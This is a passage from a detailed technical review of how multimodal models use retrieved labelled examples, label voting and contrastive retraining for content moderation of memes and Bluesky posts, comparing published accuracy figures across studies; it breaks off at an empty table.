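Neither scored well, and the model given examples without images stayed within five points of the vote throughout. Without any examples, the model scored 0 percent, because the scoring accepted only the exact label and the prompt didn't list the labels. The examples therefore helped partly by showing it which words to answer with. When the researchers picked 16 examples that all had the correct label, the model scored 100 percent. It may have copied the label, or it may have given that answer because the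 examples showed no other label.

Tampering with the examples gives better evidence. With similar examples, removing the images or swapping in random ones hardly lowered the scores, while replacing the answers with random ones lowered them a lot. Forcing equal numbers of each label hurt both the model and the vote. According to the table above, a model that counts labels would behave this way. But when the examples were chosen at random, Baldassini and colleagues found that removing the images lowered accuracy on classification tasks almost to the level without examples.

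The model also tended to repeat the last example. When answering questions about images, it gave exactly the same answer as the last example in about 12 percent of cases, excluding yes-or-no answers. When captioning images, it repeated the last caption in 24 percent of cases with four examples and 4 percent with 32. The last example was normally the most similar one. When the researchers reversed the order, the model copied less often but still favoured the most recent examples over the most similar ones.

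The vote did worse than the model on captions and open questions, so the tie applies only to choosing among fixed labels. Moderation is usually that kind of task, so an operator with IDEFICS 9B could have done about as well by counting the labels of the retrieved examples instead of running the model, using far less compute.

### Do newer models do more than count?

The evidence from 2025 mostly supports the older picture. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, tested newer models on questions about images, with no examples and with one, two, four or eight. This table shows accuracy without examples and then the best of the four results with them, which flatters the examples slightly:

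| | Everyday knowledge | Science questions | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.4 → 91.2 | 91.2 → 91.6 | 70.2 → 70.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 87.4 → 86.9 | 98.1 → 97.8 | 62.4 → 59.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 84.0 → 84.0 | 84.0 → 84.4 | 42.5 → 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.5 → 90.0 | 88.0 → 89.7 | 62.5 → 64.3 |

Llama gained far more on two other datasets, going from 54 to 75 percent on one and from 20 to 44 percent on the other. Scoring on both depended on the wording of the answer, so the examples may mostly have taught Llama to answer in the expected form.

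Huang and colleagues also compared similar examples with random ones. Similar examples worked better for Llama on several datasets, which they attribute to similar questions having similar answers that the model can imitate. Random examples worked better for a version of Llama trained to reason before answering. Adding correct worked reasoning to the examples made little difference to the two reasoning models they tried it on. In the Mastodon test, by contrast, examples with reasons for their labels did much better than bare labels, but the tasks differ. A capable model has little to learn from examples of science questions, because their answers are the same whoever asks, whereas what counts as "rude" depends partly on the platform.

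In October 2026, a Princeton team published results that revise the earlier view. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to contradict what models learned in training, for instance by giving a peacock three legs. A model often answers "two" when asked how many legs the peacock has. The examples were other pictures with correct answers, chosen at random but with the labels as evenly balanced as possible. Copying the labels of similar images or favouring the most common label therefore could not explain a gain.

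With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B improved by 27 points on the edited pictures and by 3 on ordinary ones. If the examples had taught it only the format, its scores on both kinds of picture should have risen about equally. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and their gains were more even.

To check whether the pictures in the examples mattered, the researchers replaced them with blank ones in tests on the 32-billion-parameter version:

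| | No examples | 16 examples | 16 examples, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 32% | 54% | 28% |
| Naming an animal's colour | 80% | 92% | 76% |
| Naming a traffic sign's shape | 86% | 95% | 82% |

With blank images, every gain became a loss. In a separate test on simple drawings, 32 examples with shuffled labels reduced the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter model from 81 to 58 percent. The 2-billion-parameter model stayed at about 63 percent, so it either did not use the labels or used them only to learn the format. A large model evidently relies on the link between picture and label, even when the link is wrong. A store of past cases with many labelling errors might therefore reduce a strong model's accuracy more than a weak one's.

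The examples didn't teach the model to count, though. When Wang and colleagues asked it to count 8 to 16 shapes in a drawing, examples didn't reliably improve accuracy, and they lowered it for some numbers. But examples of counting plain shapes raised accuracy on counting animals' legs from 32 to 44 percent. The researchers conclude that examples lead the model to use an ability it already has, instead of relying on what is usually true. As some support for this, they found that examples made the models internally give less weight to the parts of the image that identified the animal and more to the parts that showed the answer.

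This adds a possibility to the original three. A model that flags "Lock up whoever baked it" because such words usually accompany a threat makes much the same mistake as one that says every peacock has two legs. A few well-chosen cases might get it to take the cake in the image into account. The study did not test moderation, however, and its results depended heavily on which 16 examples the model was given. In leg counting, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 15 points across ten sets of examples.

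Other recent work helps explain why older and smaller models get less from pictures. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025), dos Santos, Colombini and Avila found that seven models writing captions paid attention mainly to the text in the examples. They also found that training a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on examples. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism for copying, called the induction head. This component finds an earlier item like the current one and repeats what came after it. In that study, training on images and text together mainly refined the head that matches labels.

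So large recent models can learn more than label counts from examples. It is less clear whether they do so when the examples are near-copies of the post under review, because Wang and colleagues didn't select examples for similarity, and neither they nor Huang and colleagues report a neighbour vote for comparison.

### Tweets as examples for memes

If a model picks up a general idea of what counts as hateful from examples, the examples needn't be memes. Hee, Kumaresan and Lee tested this in *Bridging Modalities* with two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. They took one set of examples from Latent Hatred, a collection of about 22,000 text posts, many with implicit or coded hate, and another from the Hateful Memes training set. The models judged 500 other memes from Hateful Memes and 1,000 from MAMI, the set of misogynistic memes.

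Both models took only text as input. A separate program captioned each meme's image, and the models received the caption along with the meme's own text. The comparison was therefore between tweets and written descriptions of memes.

The researchers chose 4, 8 or 16 examples at random or with one of two word-matching formulas, BM25 and the similar TF-IDF. Each formula compared the meme under review with either the text of the stored posts or Mistral-7B's explanations of their labels. The five selection methods and three prompt lengths gave each model 15 results per test set and type of example. The "best" columns below show the highest accuracy of the 15. The finding that tweets work better than memes as examples is based on these best results. The averages, calculated from the published tables, support this finding less strongly.

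| Accuracy | No examples | Tweets, best | Memes, best | Tweets, average | Memes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B on Hateful Memes | 61.4% | 66.0% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2-7B on Hateful Memes | 62.4% | 65.4% | 63.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Mistral-7B on MAMI | 61.9% | 70.5% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2-7B on MAMI | 61.4% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 66.2% | 65.6% |

The best result with tweets beat the best with memes every time, but only by about two points or less. Two points on Hateful Memes is about ten memes. On average, tweets lead by around one point, though memes lead for Mistral on MAMI. The safer conclusion is that tweets worked about as well as captioned memes, which is still useful to a platform with plenty of labelled text and few labelled memes.

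Hee and colleagues suggest two plausible reasons why tweets worked better than memes as examples, that the captions oversimplify the images and that Latent Hatred covers more topics. Benign confounders could be a third, since matching by wording may retrieve them. With four meme examples matched by BM25 on text and caption, Mistral scored 59.2 percent on Hateful Memes, compared with 62.2 percent for random memes and 65.8 percent for tweets matched by their text. But Qwen2 did slightly better with matched memes than with random ones, so only Mistral's results support this third explanation.

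Copying can't account for much of the improvement on MAMI. Four random tweets raised Mistral's accuracy there from 61.9 to 65.5 percent and Qwen2's from 61.4 to 65.3, which was most of the average gain for either model. Random tweets don't especially resemble the meme under review, so the models probably learned from them roughly what to flag. The researchers' error analysis found that relevant tweets helped the models catch hateful memes they would have missed, but that tweets with derogatory language led them to flag some neutral memes they had judged correctly without examples.

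### Asking the model which examples help

Selection by similarity assumes that the most similar example is the most useful. Allabadi, Sodano and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, published in June, tested this directly and then trained a retriever on the answer. Their training signal comes from the multimodal model itself:

1. Take a labelled training image and find its 16 or so nearest neighbours with an ordinary image encoder.
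2. Ask the model for an answer without any example.
3. Ask again with each neighbour as the only example, one at a time.
4. Mark each neighbour as helpful or unhelpful by comparing the answers with the correct one.
5. Retrain the encoder so that helpful neighbours end up close to the image and unhelpful ones further away.

For the last step, the researchers use a contrastive loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. For an image i and a helpful neighbour j it is

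loss = −log( exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k)/τ) )

Here sim is cosine similarity, k runs over all the other images in the training batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close images from distant ones. The loss falls as j moves closer to i relative to the other images. Of these, the unhelpful neighbours are the most useful for training because the original encoder placed them close to i.

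Helpful neighbours had an average rank of about 8 out of 16 by similarity, close to the 8.5 expected if they were scattered at random. This average may understate how well similarity predicts usefulness. For classification and question answering, the published formula marks a neighbour as helpful whenever the model answers correctly with it, even if the model was already right without it. With an easy image, all 16 neighbours can count as helpful, and their average rank is then exactly 8.5 however good the ranking is.

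The accuracy scores are more informative. The middle column shows the best of three encoders that select by image similarity (for GPT-4o, the only one tested):

| | No example | Most similar example | GRIP's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pet breeds | 75.9% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, land use | 69.0% | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, science questions | 78.2% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
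| Idefics2-8B, textures | 43.7% | 55.8% | 61.3% |
| Idefics2-8B, pet breeds | 55.0% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| Idefics2-8B, land use | 66.4% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o, science questions | 79.3% | 84.8% | 85.9% |

GRIP beat retrieval by similarity on all six tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on three of six with Idefics2-8B. The retriever used with GPT-4o was trained on Idefics2's answers, so an operator might train a retriever on a cheap open model's answers and use it with a commercial model. But most of GPT-4o's gain came from having a similar example, and GRIP added only about a point.

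Label copying could explain much of the classification results. The nearest picture to a photo of a beagle is often another beagle, and a model that repeats its label will be right. Such neighbours also tend to be marked as helpful, so the retriever may partly be learning to recognise breeds. Allabadi and colleagues don't compare their system with using the retrieved example's label as the answer, a comparison in which IDEFICS did poorly.

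GRIP was not built for moderation or tested on moderation data. It also retrieves by image alone, so the burnt cake would bring up the same example whether the user had written a joke about prison or a real threat. The idea should carry over to posts if the encoder also took the text as input. A near-copy with the opposite label would then count as unhelpful if it misled the model, and training would push it away from the post.

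### A model that looks for its own examples

*GRIP* supplies one example, which the model does not choose. *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) trained models to assemble the examples themselves. The model first writes a search request, which can describe a picture, describe a type of question, or point to an image to find more like it. Each search returns up to six previews, with small images and shortened text but no answers. The model then chooses which examples to read in full, including their answers. It can keep or discard what it has read, search again, and decide when it has enough. A fresh call then answers the question with the chosen examples in the prompt.

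Training began with the model imitating its own successful searches. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each search of roughly

reward = average answer score − a × (length of chosen examples / limit) − b × (total text processed / limit)

where a and b set the price of using more text. A search that ran out of resources before producing a usable set got a fixed penalty.

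On seven benchmarks of reading, charts, mathematics and similar tasks, three models trained this way scored 11.6 points higher on average than the same models with examples retrieved by MMICES. This conventional method, from *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023), ranks examples by both image and text. The trained models used only 3.5 examples on average.

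Some of that gain came from better answering, though, because training also made the models better at using examples they hadn't chosen. A fairer test is to let a trained Qwen3.5-9B pick four examples for a model that had no such training. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, averaged 72.5 percent on three visual understanding benchmarks without examples, 73.6 percent with similar examples and 77.1 percent with the examples Qwen picked.

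How much examples help the untrained models also depends on the task. Four random examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over the seven benchmarks from 46.9 to 50.7 percent. Accuracy rose from 29 to 56 percent on VL-ICL Bench, whose tasks depend on the examples, while the average over the other six didn't change. Moderation probably falls between these two cases, since a model's training covers roughly what an insult is but not how a particular platform treats it.

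Li and colleagues didn't design ActICL for moderation, and none of the benchmarks involves it. Computation would be one obstacle, because the standard limit for a single question is 20 steps and almost 200,000 tokens (word pieces), far more than a full policy prompt needs. Disputed labels could be another. Reading a case reveals its verdict, so a model that already leaned towards calling the cake post rude could keep the cases judged rude and drop the rest. Rewarding correct answers should discourage this where the right answer is clear, but the benchmarks don't test ActICL on posts that human reviewers disagree about.

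## Voting over labelled neighbours and retraining the similarity measure

When Baldassini and colleagues gave an older multimodal model similar labelled posts, it did about as well as a program that only counted the posts' labels. It may therefore be better to keep the posts out of the prompt and use them in another way, and researchers have tried three on hateful memes. LOREHM counts the neighbours' labels and gives the model the result. MIND retrieves similar memes but ignores their labels. Retrieval-guided contrastive learning retrains the similarity measure and then classifies each meme by a vote over its neighbours' labels. It has the largest reported gain of the three, though most of that gain comes from the vote rather than the retraining.

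### A majority label and a list of lessons

LOREHM is the system that Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Low-Resource Harmful Meme Detection with LMM Agents*. It needs only 50 labelled memes, half of them harmful, and no training:

1. Embed each meme with CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders, and add the two embeddings with a weight of 0.2 for the picture and 0.8 for the text.
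2. For a new meme, find the five most similar of the 50 and take the majority label.
3. In advance, have the model judge all 50 memes without help, and keep the ones it gets wrong.
4. Show the model each mistake, and have it add, edit, endorse or reject rules on a list of at most ten.
5. Give the model the new meme, the majority label and the rules, and ask for its reasoning and a verdict.

The prompt presents the majority label as the output of a classifier. If the model disagrees, it must give "exceptionally thorough and persuasive reasons".

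The rules are a short policy that the model writes from its own mistakes. Six of the ten rules that GPT-4o wrote for HarMeme, the collection of COVID-19 memes, mention health measures or health crises. One of its rules for Hateful Memes is that giving animals human traits is generally acceptable. Other rules, such as advice to consider the broader context, are too vague to decide many cases.

The table shows accuracy with each part alone and with both. For prompts with 50 examples, the researchers replaced the example images with written descriptions because models at the time handled 50 images badly.

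| | HarMeme | Hateful Memes | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 67.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, 50 examples in the prompt | 71.8% | 66.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o, majority label only | 72.0% | 67.2% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o, rules only | 70.9% | 67.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o, both | 74.6% | 70.2% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-34B, no examples | 65.8% | 64.0% | 72.2% |
| LLaVA-34B, majority label only | 74.6% | 60.0% | 71.6% |
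| LLaVA-34B, rules only | 68.9% | 64.8% | 73.6% |
| LLaVA-34B, both | 73.7% | 65.6% | 75.4% |

On Hateful Memes, GPT-4o reached 70.2 percent accuracy with LOREHM, compared with 66.6 percent with 50 examples. That is 18 more correct verdicts on the 500-meme test set. LOREHM's two parts improved on the zero-shot score by 2.2 and 2.8 points separately and by 5.2 points together. Because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, the two parts seem to correct different errors.

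Huang and colleagues report in an appendix that the majority label alone, without any multimodal model, has a macro F1 of about 79 on HarMeme, 59 on Hateful Memes and 70 on MAMI. The full system with GPT-4o scores 73 on HarMeme, so GPT-4o must have overridden many correct votes there, and an operator would have done better to use the vote alone.

On Hateful Memes, the vote performed worse than GPT-4o alone, yet GPT-4o still improved when given the result. A weak hint can help a model that ignores it when it is wrong, which LLaVA-34B apparently couldn't do. Its macro F1 fell from 64 to 60, close to the vote's own score, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it trusted the label. The prompt's demand for exceptional reasons to disagree probably made this more likely.

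### Similar memes without their labels

A new joke may spread before anyone has labelled examples of it. *MIND* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrieves the three most similar memes from a collection and ignores their labels. The model reads these memes one at a time, without seeing the meme under review, and updates a list of at most five rules for judging memes of this kind. It then does the same in reverse order, because the first memes in a sequence influence the list more than the last. Each list goes to a separate copy of the model, along with the meme under review. If the two copies disagree, a third reads their arguments and decides. This takes eight or nine calls per meme, about eight times the computation of a zero-shot verdict.

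Without labels, the rules can't contain anything about a particular platform's decisions, so they have to come from what the model already associates with harm. For one COVID-19 meme, the lists included sensible rules against misinformation and mocking public health crises, but also one about removing memes that violate copyright. Such rules could still help if a small model has relevant knowledge that it doesn't use when asked directly for a verdict.

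The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-13B, and they include several comparisons that show where the gain comes from:

| Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B | HarMeme | Hateful Memes | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other memes | 62.3% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| Three similar memes, no labels | 62.7% | 57.2% | 59.7% |
| Three random memes with labels | 60.5% | 56.6% | 61.0% |
| Three similar memes with labels | 66.1% | 60.6% | 66.7% |
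| MIND with random memes | 65.0% | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| MIND with similar memes | 68.9% | 60.8% | 68.9% |

Just showing the model unlabelled memes barely helped, but having it write rules about them helped even when the memes were random. On Hateful Memes, using similar memes instead of random ones raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, or two memes out of 500. On HarMeme it raised accuracy by four points, but MIND's lead over a program that never flags anything, which would score 65.0 percent, is also about four points.

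The four-example experiments on memes left open whether similar examples help in the prompt. In the rows with labels, similar memes beat random ones by 4 to 6 points on all three collections, including Hateful Memes with its benign confounders. So similar examples can help, at least with this model, which is old and started from a low score. MIND beat the similar labelled examples by 0.2 to 2.8 points without using labels.

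Stronger models gained less. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Liu and colleagues report that the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B gained about two points in accuracy, but some of the F1 scores they give for it must be wrong. On Hateful Memes they report a macro F1 of 68.4 and an accuracy of 66.4, and macro F1 can't exceed accuracy when half the test set is harmful.

MIND and LOREHM use the same version of CLIP and test on the same three collections. Both teams searched for the best weights, but MIND gives the picture 0.8 and the text 0.2, the reverse of LOREHM. The two systems use their neighbours differently, so different weights might suit them. The weights also might not matter much, or the searches might have mostly fitted noise. CLIP similarity seems to have no natural setting at which it matches similarity in harm. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that embeddings may miss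 what makes highly contextual memes alike.

### Training the measure on labels

Retrieval-guided contrastive learning addresses this by changing the embeddings. Two memes should end up close together if they have similar content and the same label, and far apart if they have similar content and opposite labels. The method repeats these steps for each meme in a labelled training set:

1. Find the most similar meme with the same label.
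2. Find the most similar meme with the opposite label, which is often a benign confounder.
3. Adjust the embeddings to bring the first pair closer together and move the second pair apart.

With s⁺ as the cosine similarity to the same-label meme and s⁻ as the similarity to the opposite-label meme, the loss is

loss = −log( e^s⁺ / (e^s⁺ + e^s⁻) ) = log( 1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺) )

The second form shows that the loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. *GRIP* used a loss of the same family but defined helpful neighbours by the model's answers, whereas here they are defined by the labels.

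Take the burnt cake captioned "This is how you turned out", which is mean, and the five stored memes from the earlier example, plus two new ones. The similarities after training are invented, like those before it:

| Stored meme | Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same burnt cake, "Left in the oven too long" | acceptable | 0.65 | −0.70 |
| Smiling graduate, "This is how you turned out" | acceptable | 0.60 | −0.60 |
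| Rotten apple, "And this is you" | mean | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Crumpled shirt, "Made me think of you" | mean | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Flat tyre, "You, in one picture" | mean | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Wilted bouquet, "Your spitting image" | mean | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Melted snowman, "Spring came early" | acceptable | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Before training, the closest same-label meme is the apple and the closest opposite-label meme is the other cake, so the loss is log(1 + e^0.12) = 0.75. After training, the same two memes would give a loss of log(1 + e^−1.60) = 0.18. But the snowman has by then replaced the other cake as the closest acceptable meme, so the loss is log(1 + e^−0.60) = 0.44. The system repeats the search during training so that it keeps training on the memes it currently confuses most.

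Contrastive training can greatly change the similarity between real embeddings. In a 2023 study, Mei and colleagues show three hand-picked hateful memes with two confounders each. In the classifier HateCLIPper, these pairs had similarities between 0.70 and 0.91 before contrastive training and between −0.57 and −1.00 after it. Accuracy rose from 66.7 to 83.3 percent on a set of 24 confounder memes, a gain of only four memes, and from 76.0 to 78.8 percent on the full test set. Leaving out either kind of retrieved neighbour in training lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

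The same group later applied the method to multimodal models, as described in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study whose four-example results appear above. Training has two stages. The first fine-tunes the multimodal model to name the correct label and jointly trains a small added network that turns the model's internal state into an embedding. The second freezes the multimodal model and trains only the added parts, using the contrastive loss and an ordinary classification loss. Qwen2-VL-7B, trained and tested on Hateful Memes, reached 82.1 percent accuracy, compared with 78.6 percent after conventional fine-tuning.

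### A vote among five neighbours

Once the embeddings separate the labels, the nearest neighbours can decide the verdict. Mei and colleagues compute

score = σ( Σₖ yₖ × sim(k, t) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

where t is the meme under review and k runs over its nearest neighbours. The value yₖ is +1 if neighbour k is hateful and −1 if it is benign. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the meme if the score is above 0.5, which happens when the sum is above zero.

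With five neighbours and the similarities from before training, the cake meme's sum is

−0.65 − 0.60 + 0.53 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.08

and its score is 0.52. The verdict is "mean", which is correct, but only just. With three neighbours, the sum would be −0.72 and the verdict wrong. After training, the two confounders are no longer among the five nearest memes, and the sum is

0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.30 = 2.95

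with a score of 0.95. That isn't a 95 percent probability, because the sum also grows with the number of neighbours. If 12 out of 20 neighbours were hateful and all had a similarity of 0.9, the score would be 0.97, even though eight of them had the opposite label.

### Moving to another collection

The system did much better than a conventionally fine-tuned model on memes from a dataset neither was trained on. Mei and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on Hateful Memes, then had it classify HarMeme memes by voting over labelled examples from HarMeme's training set. It reached an AUC of 88.8. The same model, conventionally fine-tuned on Hateful Memes and given four HarMeme examples in the prompt, reached 67.2.

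Those two systems differ in their training, in how they use labelled memes, and in how many they use per verdict. An appendix separates the training from the rest:

| AUC on HarMeme | Four examples in the prompt | Vote over neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Conventional fine-tuning on Hateful Memes | 67.2 | 84.5 |
| Contrastive method on Hateful Memes | 73.2 | 88.8 |

Of the 21.6-point difference, 17.3 points come from replacing the prompt with a vote, and only 4.3 from the contrastive method. Even with the untrained model's internal state as the embedding, voting reached an AUC of 80.1, well above any of the results with four examples. An operator who can read a model's internal state could reach that AUC without training anything.

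The vote also draws on many more labels than the prompt. By default it uses 20 neighbours chosen from the 3,013 labelled memes in HarMeme's training set, while the prompt contains four. Mei and colleagues call this a low-resource setting because the model's parameters don't change, even though it draws on thousands of labelled memes on the new topic. With that many labels, the operator could also fine-tune on HarMeme directly, which gave an AUC of 91.8 with the conventional method and 93.2 with the contrastive one. The transfer therefore saves retraining but not much labelling, and its AUC is three or four points lower.

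The similarity measure carries over to HarMeme better than the trained model's own answers, which had an AUC of only 64.5 there, or the classifier trained along with it, which had 57.9. On the collection used for training, the vote, the model's answers and the classifier all did about equally well. The classifier keeps the dividing line it learned from the old memes, while the vote gets a new one from the new labels.

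The contrastive loss helps keep the measure general. When the researchers dropped it from the second stage and kept only the classification loss, the vote's AUC on HarMeme fell to 82.9, below the 86.3 they got by skipping the second stage. Training only to classify Hateful Memes probably discards distinctions that matter on other datasets.

HarMeme was the most favourable of the six collections. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2-VL-7B after training on another collection. The four-example scores are for the conventionally fine-tuned model:

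| | Four examples | Contrastive method and vote | Same verdict for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 62.4% | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| Hateful Memes | 60.6% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| MAMI | 66.0% | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| PrideMM | 55.4% | 69.3% | 51.3% |
| Harm-P | 56.4% | 64.5% | 51.3% |
| MultiOFF | 62.0% | 63.8% | 61.1% |

Voting beat prompting with four examples on every collection, but on MultiOFF, which has only 445 labelled memes to retrieve from, it barely beat giving every meme the same label. HarMeme seems unusually well suited to voting, since LOREHM's vote did well there with 50 memes and no training. The memes in HarMeme probably repeat the same people and jokes, with the same labels.

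Mei and colleagues also conclude that their system surpasses GPT-4o. That holds on HarMeme, but on MAMI, GPT-4o without any examples scores higher than their trained system. Mei and colleagues measured 62.9 percent for GPT-4o on MAMI, while Huang and colleagues measured 80.5 percent when they prompted it to reason first.

Results on Hateful Memes depend heavily on the training data. In the 2023 study, Mei and colleagues trained their embedding on HarMeme and tested it on Hateful Memes. Voting over HarMeme memes gave an AUC of 60.0. Switching the store to Hateful Memes without retraining raised it to 66.6, and training on Hateful Memes as well raised it to 86.7. HarMeme wasn't built around confounders, so a measure trained on it learns little about separating them, and new labels in the store only partly make up for that.

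### Why more neighbours help a vote

In the tests by Mei and colleagues, accuracy and AUC rose with the number of neighbours in the vote and levelled off at around 20. Adding examples to the untrained model's prompt, by contrast, didn't reliably help.

Counting more neighbours should make a vote more accurate. If each neighbour independently has the correct label 65 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 76 percent of the time and a majority of 21 about 92 percent. But real neighbours aren't independent. If a popular picture distorts the similarity measure, the search returns a whole group of memes with the wrong label, and counting more of them doesn't help. More distant neighbours are also less relevant, so the gains have to stop at some point.

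A model that reads examples isn't guaranteed to average over them as a vote does. It may give most weight to the last example or get distracted by details of the others. MIND, whose model reads each neighbour and writes rules about it, did best with few memes and gradually worse with more.

### What the training costs

Training takes little computation. Mei and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on Hateful Memes in about four hours on a single consumer graphics card, including ten minutes for the contrastive stage. The 2023 system, built on CLIP, took less than half an hour to train.

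Labels are the larger expense, since the Hateful Memes training set has 8,500 of them. The operator also needs access to the model's internal state, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. An operator could avoid this by training a small CLIP-based similarity measure and passing its vote to a commercial model, as LOREHM does with an untrained measure. Neither team tested that combination. It might help most on Hateful Memes, where LOREHM's vote was weakest.

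Retraining the similarity measure also means that the pre-trained model is no longer used as it comes. Correcting a label in the store still works, and Mei and colleagues suggest keeping separate stores for different cultures. But the old labels have also shaped the measure. Suppose the platform decides that "This is how you turned out" under a burnt cake is harmless teasing. The operator relabels that meme, but the embeddings still place it near memes of rotten apples and flat tyres. If the operator missed any of those, they will keep outvoting the corrected label. Retraining would be safer after a change as large as the one at Xiaohongshu, which altered a fifth of the labels in *CaseLaw*.

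### When the deciding fact isn't in the meme

Contrastive training can only separate memes that differ in ways the encoder can detect. Two posts with the same picture and the same words have the same embedding, however long the training runs. Suppose most people who post the burnt cake with "Lock up whoever baked it" are joking about their own kitchens, but some post it to harass a baker who has been in the local news. When the closest same-label post and the closest opposite-label post are identical, s⁺ equals s⁻ and the loss stays at log 2, about 0.69. If seven in ten such posts are jokes, a vote can at best label them all as jokes and get three in ten wrong.

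A multimodal model can use some facts that a post leaves out, because it learned them in earlier training. Mei and colleagues discuss a hateful meme that makes sense only with some knowledge of Japanese culture. The conventionally fine-tuned model did not flag it, but the contrastively trained one did. The embedding comes from the multimodal model's internal state, so it can include such background knowledge, and training can then adjust the similarity measure to give that knowledge weight.

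For anything more recent than the model, the labels in the store are the only source of information. Huang and colleagues give the example of a pandemic meme that reads "ARREST BILL GATES" and looks like a variation on an earlier meme about vaccines. The text doesn't show that opponents of vaccination were spreading such memes. If a reviewer who knew this labelled the earlier meme harmful, the system can use some of that knowledge by retrieving the labelled meme when it checks the variation. But the label doesn't include the reason, so an innocent joke about Gates would also be matched to the earlier meme and become more likely to be classified as harmful, until reviewers had labelled enough innocent jokes too.

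## Bluesky posts, where the most similar examples caused over-flagging

Retrieval can make an innocent joke look like a violation if the store of past decisions holds few innocent jokes, and something similar happened with Bluesky posts. In the second half of their experiments on ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues replaced most of the policy in the prompt with past decisions. The best models did about as well as they had with the policy when every post came with the same typical examples, but the models wrongly flagged acceptable posts about twice as often when each post came with the examples most similar to it.

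### A hundred examples

Each post needed a hundred examples, ten for each of Bluesky's nine harm labels and ten safe ones. The violations came from posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, excluding any in the benchmark. The safe examples came from a pool of 844,344 posts by 194 official accounts, which was also the source of the benchmark's safe set. Majumdar and colleagues selected the violations at random, by closeness to the label's average embedding (prototypical examples), or by closeness to the post under review.

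They call the last method "contextual", but it doesn't give the model the thread, the author's earlier posts or any background. The prompt also doesn't explain why Bluesky chose each example's label.

For the cake post, the prototypical "rude" examples would be the insults that make up most of that category. Singh and colleagues grouped Bluesky's rude posts by content and found personal attacks, many of them political, and plain accusations of idiocy. The most similar "rude" examples would instead be ten sneers about food and cooking, and the most similar "threat" examples might be ten demands that somebody go to prison. The most similar safe examples might be a charity's post about a bake sale and a museum's post about bread ovens.

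The open-weight models couldn't handle a hundred posts with images in one call, so Majumdar and colleagues split the task into three. One call covered the four sexual labels, another covered graphic media and self-harm, and the third covered "intolerant", "rude" and "threat". Each call included ten examples per label and ten safe examples, and a post counted as a violation if any call flagged it. Two open models still couldn't fit the examples, which left eight open models and two commercial ones.

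### Typical examples against the full policy

The published rates give these counts for the 24 violations and 964 acceptable posts in the random set:

| Random posts | Correct flags, policy | Wrong flags, policy | F1, policy | Correct flags, prototypical | Wrong flags, prototypical | F1, prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 0.52 | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
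| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

For Gemini, the two prompts differ by a single wrong flag, which is negligible in a sample this small. GPT-5.6's F1 also barely changed, but with the examples it caught seven more violations and wrongly flagged 25 more acceptable posts. Gemma 4 changed in much the same way. Only about one in five of the additional flags was correct, so whether the examples helped these two models depends on how much an operator minds missing violations.

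The same tradeoff does less harm on the near-moderated posts, where about a third are unsafe. With prototypical examples, Gemma 4's F1 was 0.82, one point above its score with the policy, and GPT-5.6's was 0.76, three points below its own.

Most of the other open models handled examples badly. The table shows the share of random posts that three models flagged, where the annotators flagged 2.4 percent:

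| | Bluesky policy | Prototypical examples | Most similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.4% | 21.8% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.0% | under 6% |

Gemma 3, an older open model, went from 28.1 percent with prototypical examples to 55.1 percent with the most similar ones.

### What the extra flags do to precision

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that a model wrongly flags. Pooled over all ten models, it was 13.6 percent with prototypical examples, 17.2 percent with random ones and 28.7 percent with the most similar ones. In a stream with 24 violations per 1,000 posts, those rates would give the following results, generously assuming that the model catches every violation:

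| | Prototypical | Random | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
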